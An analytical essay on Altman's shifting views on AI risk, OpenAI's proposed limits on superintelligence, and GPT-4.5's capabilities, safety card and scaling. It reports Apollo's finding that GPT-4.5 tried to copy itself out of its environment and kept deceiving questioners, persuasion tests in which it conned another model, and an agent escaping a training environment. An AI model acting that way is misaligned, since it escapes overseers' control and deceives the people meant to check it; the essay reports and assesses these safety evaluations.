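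"Three Observations" contrasts sharply with Altman's earlier writing. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought disaster would most likely come from a system that was indifferent to people and wiped them out while pursuing some other goal. That June, he told an interviewer that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). As late as February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he promised to "operate as if these risks are existential".

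Mowshowitz concluded that Altman still understood the danger and was pretending not to. The texts don't establish what Altman believed, but they do show that OpenAI hadn't dropped the subject. A month after the essay, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* listed misaligned AI as one of three broad categories of failure. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz called the document's principles very good but objected to its assumption that AI can remain a "mere tool".

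### The "unpopular" decisions

In his reply, Mowshowitz was angriest about Altman's prediction of "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety that will be unpopular". He read it as a plan to push ahead with AGI against the overwhelming wishes of the public, on the grounds that otherwise China would win.

But Altman's wording suggests that he expected people to dislike the safety decisions and limitations themselves, which he mentioned as an exception to a general move towards giving individuals more power. He had made a similar point in 2023, when he promised "more caution than many users would like". A commenter on Mowshowitz's post also took the sentence to mean restrictions, such as models refusing requests and OpenAI withholding its latest models or information about them from the public. The commenter was no less critical of Altman, and suspected that he would present such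 restrictions as safety measures so that people would get angry at safety instead of at him.

China doesn't appear in the essay either, but Altman gave only two likely futures, one with more individual empowerment and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to control their people. He left out a future in which countries agree to slow down. When he wrote that collective opinion mattered, he meant opinion on how to integrate AGI into society, so he was assuming that someone would build it. Mowshowitz misread the sentence, but he had grounds for complaining that Altman wasn't offering the public a choice about whether to build AGI.

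### From "alignment first" to limits on superintelligence

Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman explicitly said the first step was to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems robustly act on what people collectively want over the long term. The second was to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. This answered the complaint that he had stopped mentioning technical safety, but he still said little about losing control. His example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling. In 2015 he had worried that AI improving itself could get out of control very quickly, but now he welcomed a "larval version" of this process as a way to speed up research.

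In April 2026, Altman went further on the role of the public, writing in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment or safety problems before continuing its work, and could imagine giving up some empowerment for more resilience. In June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and "dangerous" (quoted in Reece, 2026). But TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that building an automated AI researcher was one of the main aims in the same note.

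The clearest change came on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress.

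Altman and Brockman said that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They gave a reason that goes beyond *The Gentle Singularity*. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Here they concede the main point Mowshowitz made in February 2025. They also partly meet a demand he made elsewhere in his post, where he wrote that OpenAI could keep to AI that complements workers only with international coordination, and would have to call for it.

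OpenAI has given some sign that it means this. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, even though the pause set it back against competitors. On the day of the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said his company was also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

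But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or how it would be enforced. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, since requiring proof of safeguards would be a real constraint if someone independent judged the proof. But it fairly describes the text, which would not yet stop any particular model.

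Such limits are harder to keep if Altman is right that the value of intelligence is super-exponential. Each further step would then be worth more than the last, so a developer would have the most to gain from breaking the agreement at the point where the limit matters most. Altman and Brockman didn't say what should happen to a developer that broke it.

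## GPT-4.5 and the returns to pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Four days later, Mowshowitz tentatively described it as a "Secret Third Thing", a different kind of model with better knowledge, writing and taste than its predecessors, but the wrong choice for code or hard reasoning. He disagreed both with early users who called it a breakthrough and with those who called it the company's first big failure. He asked GPT-4.5 to help edit his review of it, the first time he had done this with a model, and found it slightly helpful.

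GPT-4.5 was also very expensive. Willison listed prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 times and 15 times GPT-4o's. As with Deep Research, Mowshowitz told readers to look at the absolute price rather than the ratio. A 4,000-token answer, or roughly 3,000 words, cost 60 cents, compared with 4 cents from GPT-4o, and the extra 56 cents hardly matters to someone about to spend ten minutes reading the answer.

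The argument again doesn't cover bulk use. A company generating 100,000 such answers would have paid $60,000 instead of $4,000. Long prompts were also expensive. Willison paid $2.11 to summarize one online discussion, and about $1.93 of that was for the input text. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers. Mowshowitz said OpenAI should charge more if it had to.

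### The safety results

In the system card, OpenAI (2025) rated GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Deep Research had reached Medium in all four categories two days earlier. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the professional-level hacking exercises within 12 attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it scored 38%, 30 points below Deep Research.

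Persuasion was the exception. In one test, the model plays a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model, by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep Research took more money overall. In another test, the model has to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word without making it suspicious. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and Deep Research 24%. Both tests used an AI as the victim, so they are weak evidence about people. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to measure persuasion risk.

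Two outside groups also tested the model. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can handle, estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50% reliability. METR had an earlier version of the model for a week and used software tuned for o1, so the figure may be low. Apollo Research looked for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal against its developers' wishes. GPT-4.5 tried to copy itself out of its environment in 2% of runs of one test. Apollo had told it to pursue its goal at all costs and to be creative and proactive, and had given it a hidden scratchpad. In those runs, it kept up the deception when questioned afterwards.

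Mowshowitz thought 2% was worth worrying about even under such extreme instructions. He quoted the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared it to a tiny leak in a dam, which matters to an engineer even though nothing is flooding yet. The arithmetic supports their concern, since a 2% chance per run means about an 87% chance of at least one attempt in 100 independent runs. But Mowshowitz agreed that the result added little to what people already knew. Apollo judged the risk from scheming to be lower for GPT-4.5, which schemed in three of its six tests, than for o1, which schemed in all six.

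### "Not a frontier model"

Mowshowitz's one real objection to the card was to a sentence that began "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM". OpenAI explained that the model had no new frontier capabilities compared with its reasoning models and did worse than them on most tests for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI deleted the line within hours.

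The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* reported that OpenAI also removed a claim to have improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold, and suggested that both statements looked bad given the price. The first version of the card is still on OpenAI's file server. The current web page, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, has the same ratings and introduction. It calls GPT-4.5 "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet", but doesn't say whether GPT-4.5 is a frontier model.

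The philosopher Toby Ord had drawn attention to the deleted sentence. The deletion mattered to Mowshowitz because some of OpenAI's safety promises apply only to frontier models. He asked the company to confirm that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and to automatically treat any future model that used more compute than its predecessors as one. A developer knows how much compute it has used before it runs any safety tests. If the definition depends on test results, the developer can choose which tests count. In the GPT-4.5 system card, for example, OpenAI wrote that the model had no new frontier capabilities, yet described its results on the persuasion tests as state of the art.

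The label made little immediate difference, because OpenAI published a system card anyway. But OpenAI reused attacks written for o3-mini and Deep Research instead of having people red-team the new model directly. The label had a clearer effect seven weeks later, when an OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would have no separate system card because it was "not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

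Mowshowitz's rule probably wouldn't have changed that, since GPT-4.1 was a cheaper model that OpenAI presented as more efficient. The rule would also have missed GPT-5 if, as Epoch AI thinks, OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. A fixed threshold would instead cover too many models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would pass 10²⁶ operations, the line California uses, by the start of 2027. It would be better to count a model as frontier if it sets a record for training compute or on a test for dangerous capabilities. GPT-4.5 would have qualified on both grounds.

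### Knowledge, preference and taste

The clearest improvement was in knowledge. OpenAI reported how often each model correctly answered the short factual questions in SimpleQA and how often it made up an answer. The last column is 100% minus both figures.

| Model | Right | Made up an answer | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |
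| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% |

GPT-4.5 made up fewer answers because it could answer more questions correctly, not because it had become better at recognising when it couldn't. When it lacked the right answer, it nearly always guessed, while o1 declined to answer about one time in six. The podcast host Nathan Labenz took o3-mini's poor result as a sign that a small model can learn to reason but broad knowledge needs a large one.

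Human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, though not by much. It won about 63% of comparisons on professional queries, and 56.8% on the type of query where it did worst. In the Elo system, a win rate *p* corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so these are gaps of about 92 and 48 points. Labenz recalled that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 70 to 30, which is about 147 points.

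Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran a blind test using five prompts chosen to bring out creativity and humour. People voted on pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. GPT-4.5 won the first vote with 56% and lost the others with 43%, 35%, 35% and 36%. Karpathy offered several explanations, including that voters had poor taste, that he and other admirers were imagining the difference, and that the sample was too small. He still found GPT-4.5 more creative and funnier when he used it.

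Mowshowitz preferred GPT-4o's answer on three of the five, though he thought both answers were bad in those cases. When he asked Claude to guess which model had written each answer, its guesses were close to random. He called this "a super disappointing result". It weakens his claim that GPT-4.5 had better taste but doesn't refute it, because if two models were equally good, a given one would still lose at least four rounds out of five about 19% of the time. A commenter on his post made a stronger objection, that with GPT-3 and GPT-4 people had quickly found obvious examples of the new model doing better, without needing to appeal to taste.

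Karpathy wrote that there was an "evaluation crisis" and that he no longer knew which measurements to trust. Mowshowitz agreed that no systematic test captured what was distinctive about GPT-4.5. He could imagine designing one but did not see how to stop developers from training for it. Ethan Mollick was more hopeful. He argued that critical thinking and idea generation can be measured, and that OpenAI had hurt itself by publishing mainly the usual coding and exam results.

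### Had scaling stopped working?

GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, according to Karpathy. Disappointed observers drew different conclusions. Some thought larger pretraining runs had begun to yield less than past experience predicted. Others thought the old trend still held, but that a single step along it was hard to notice. Still others argued that, whatever the trend, OpenAI would have gained more by spending the same money on reasoning.

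The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called GPT-4.5 "mostly a nothing burger" on the afternoon of its release, and wrote that scaling was not a physical law. Mowshowitz mocked the timing but agreed that the benchmarks were disappointing enough to affect expectations. The risk researcher David Manheim concluded instead that straight lines on publicised metrics were a poor way to measure progress.

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, was puzzled by the disappointment with GPT-4.5. In his data, ten times more training compute typically added 10 points on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and 20 on competition mathematics problems. GPT-4.5 scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and on a harder mathematics contest, so it beat the trend on science.

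One commenter on Mowshowitz's post guessed that GPT-4.5 used only three or four times as much compute as GPT-4o. If so, Sevilla's rule predicts a gain of just 5 or 6 points on GPQA. The same commenter thought the improvement would have been obvious in a comparison with the original GPT-4. Another replied that people would have noticed a large jump since GPT-4 anyway, and took its absence as evidence of a slowdown.

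In *GPT-4.5: "Not a frontier model"?*, Nathan Lambert of the research institute Ai2 thought the latest GPT-4o had probably learned from GPT-4.5's outputs before GPT-4.5's release. If so, GPT-4o, the baseline for comparison, already included some of the gains from the bigger run. None of this accounts for the weak coding results, but the published scores don't establish that returns had fallen below the trend.

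OpenAI had hoped for more. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had intended the model to be GPT-5. But that disappointment does not show that the model fell below the scaling trend. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, has published notes on a discussion among the people who trained GPT-4.5. They said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in compute, so "4.5" was the right name for a model with a tenfold increase over GPT-4. They also said that the error on unseen text had fallen predictably, but that data had begun to limit them in some areas where GPT-4 had been limited mainly by compute.

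In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, which he called "quite bad scaling". At that rate, error falls in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is compute, so a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 11% of the error. A model can therefore be exactly on trend and still seem disappointing. Karpathy's experience fits this. He recalled a hackathon two years earlier where people struggled to find clear cases of GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.5 felt similar to him, with everything a little better in ways that were hard to point to.

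**A better use of compute.** Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that pretraining wasn't dead but wasn't the best use of compute in 2025, since o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. This is the most convincing of the three explanations, partly because OpenAI probably invested in GPT-4.5 well before 2025. The model's training data ended in October 2023, and Mowshowitz thought it plausible that OpenAI had finished training it in summer 2024, before releasing any reasoning model.

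Mowshowitz only half agreed with McGrew, because he thought the two kinds of training brought largely different benefits. Tyler Cowen, who liked GPT-4.5 more than almost anyone, compared it to one input in a production process with nearly fixed proportions. Extra flour makes few extra loaves without extra yeast, but the flour is still useful. He expected the model to be amazing once combined with reasoning. Lambert pointed to research showing that reinforcement learning works better on larger models, and called GPT-4.5 "ahead of its time".

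### Larger runs after GPT-4.5

Mowshowitz had written that it would be a tragedy if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 without a similar replacement. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced it for developers with the GPT-4.1 family, whose main selling points were programming and efficiency. Gwern's *'GPT-4.5' directory* records that the model later disappeared from ChatGPT's web menu too. Lambert had expected its price to fall as GPT-4's had, but OpenAI dropped the model first. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

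Mowshowitz had also thought that OpenAI might build GPT-5 by adding reasoning training to GPT-4.5. OpenAI apparently chose a smaller model instead. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why with illustrative figures. Suppose a developer has spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI estimated that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much, and that a model could match GPT-4.5's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

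The estimate covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected scaling up reasoning training to lose its cost advantage. As spending on reasoning training grows, tripling it eventually costs about as much as tripling the whole budget, and a larger pretrained model becomes attractive again. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

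That prediction came true in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training run to date, using more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining at a data centre in Texas (Lü, 2026, *After training on over 100,000 GPUs, OpenAI's new model still faces safety challenges*). The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The run shows that OpenAI again thought a huge pretraining run worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" together.

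Direct measurements of text prediction isolate the effect of pretraining better. In November 2026, OpenAI published such measurements for its base models, the versions before reasoning training, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats them as confirmation of its title. They are good evidence against the idea that pretraining stopped producing gains in 2025. But OpenAI plotted the results by date, not by compute, so they don't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods and data.

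Better methods can greatly reduce the compute that pretraining needs. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small AI company Magic, reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic also trained a series of models, each with roughly ten times the compute of the one before, and its error measure on private code fell by 10%, then 9%, then 4%.

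### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI's figures are for log-perplexity, and perplexity is also the yardstick that Altman and Brockman suggested for their proposed limits on superintelligence. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *n* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

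A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The test text must not appear in the training data, or a model can score well by memorising it. In the discussion Lockwood quotes, OpenAI's researchers said their best test was the company's internal code, because they knew it wasn't on the internet. But competitors are supposed to share the measure, and OpenAI can't give them the code without making it less private.

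In early December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on measurement. But he objected that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning.

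GPT-4.5 is a good example of what worries him. Measured by perplexity, it would probably have counted as OpenAI's most advanced model in February 2025, ahead of the early o3 inside Deep Research. Yet Deep Research was much better at programming and hacking. Using perplexity as the measure would have met Mowshowitz's demand that OpenAI recognise its largest model as a frontier model, but it would have missed the model with the more dangerous skills.

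### The forecasters

GPT-4.5 also made some forecasters expect advanced AI later. Eli Lifland lengthened his timelines, provided his first impression held up, because the model seemed little better than GPT-4o and worse at coding than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, despite costing 10 to 25 times as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that his median forecast had slipped to 2028. He attributed this mostly to a separate argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, but said the apparent slowdown in pretraining had no doubt influenced him.

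Both men worked on the "AI 2027" scenario, published by the AI Futures Project. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved sharply the other way in November 2026. Its authors all now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed development a great deal. They put the chance of AI outperforming top experts at almost every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

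Lifland and Kokotajlo relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, rather than on a new measurement of pretraining. They had correctly read GPT-4.5 as a sign that a larger pretraining run alone wouldn't bring such systems quickly. But GPT-4.5 was a poor guide to the overall pace of progress because developers could also use reasoning training, which they later combined with larger pretraining runs.
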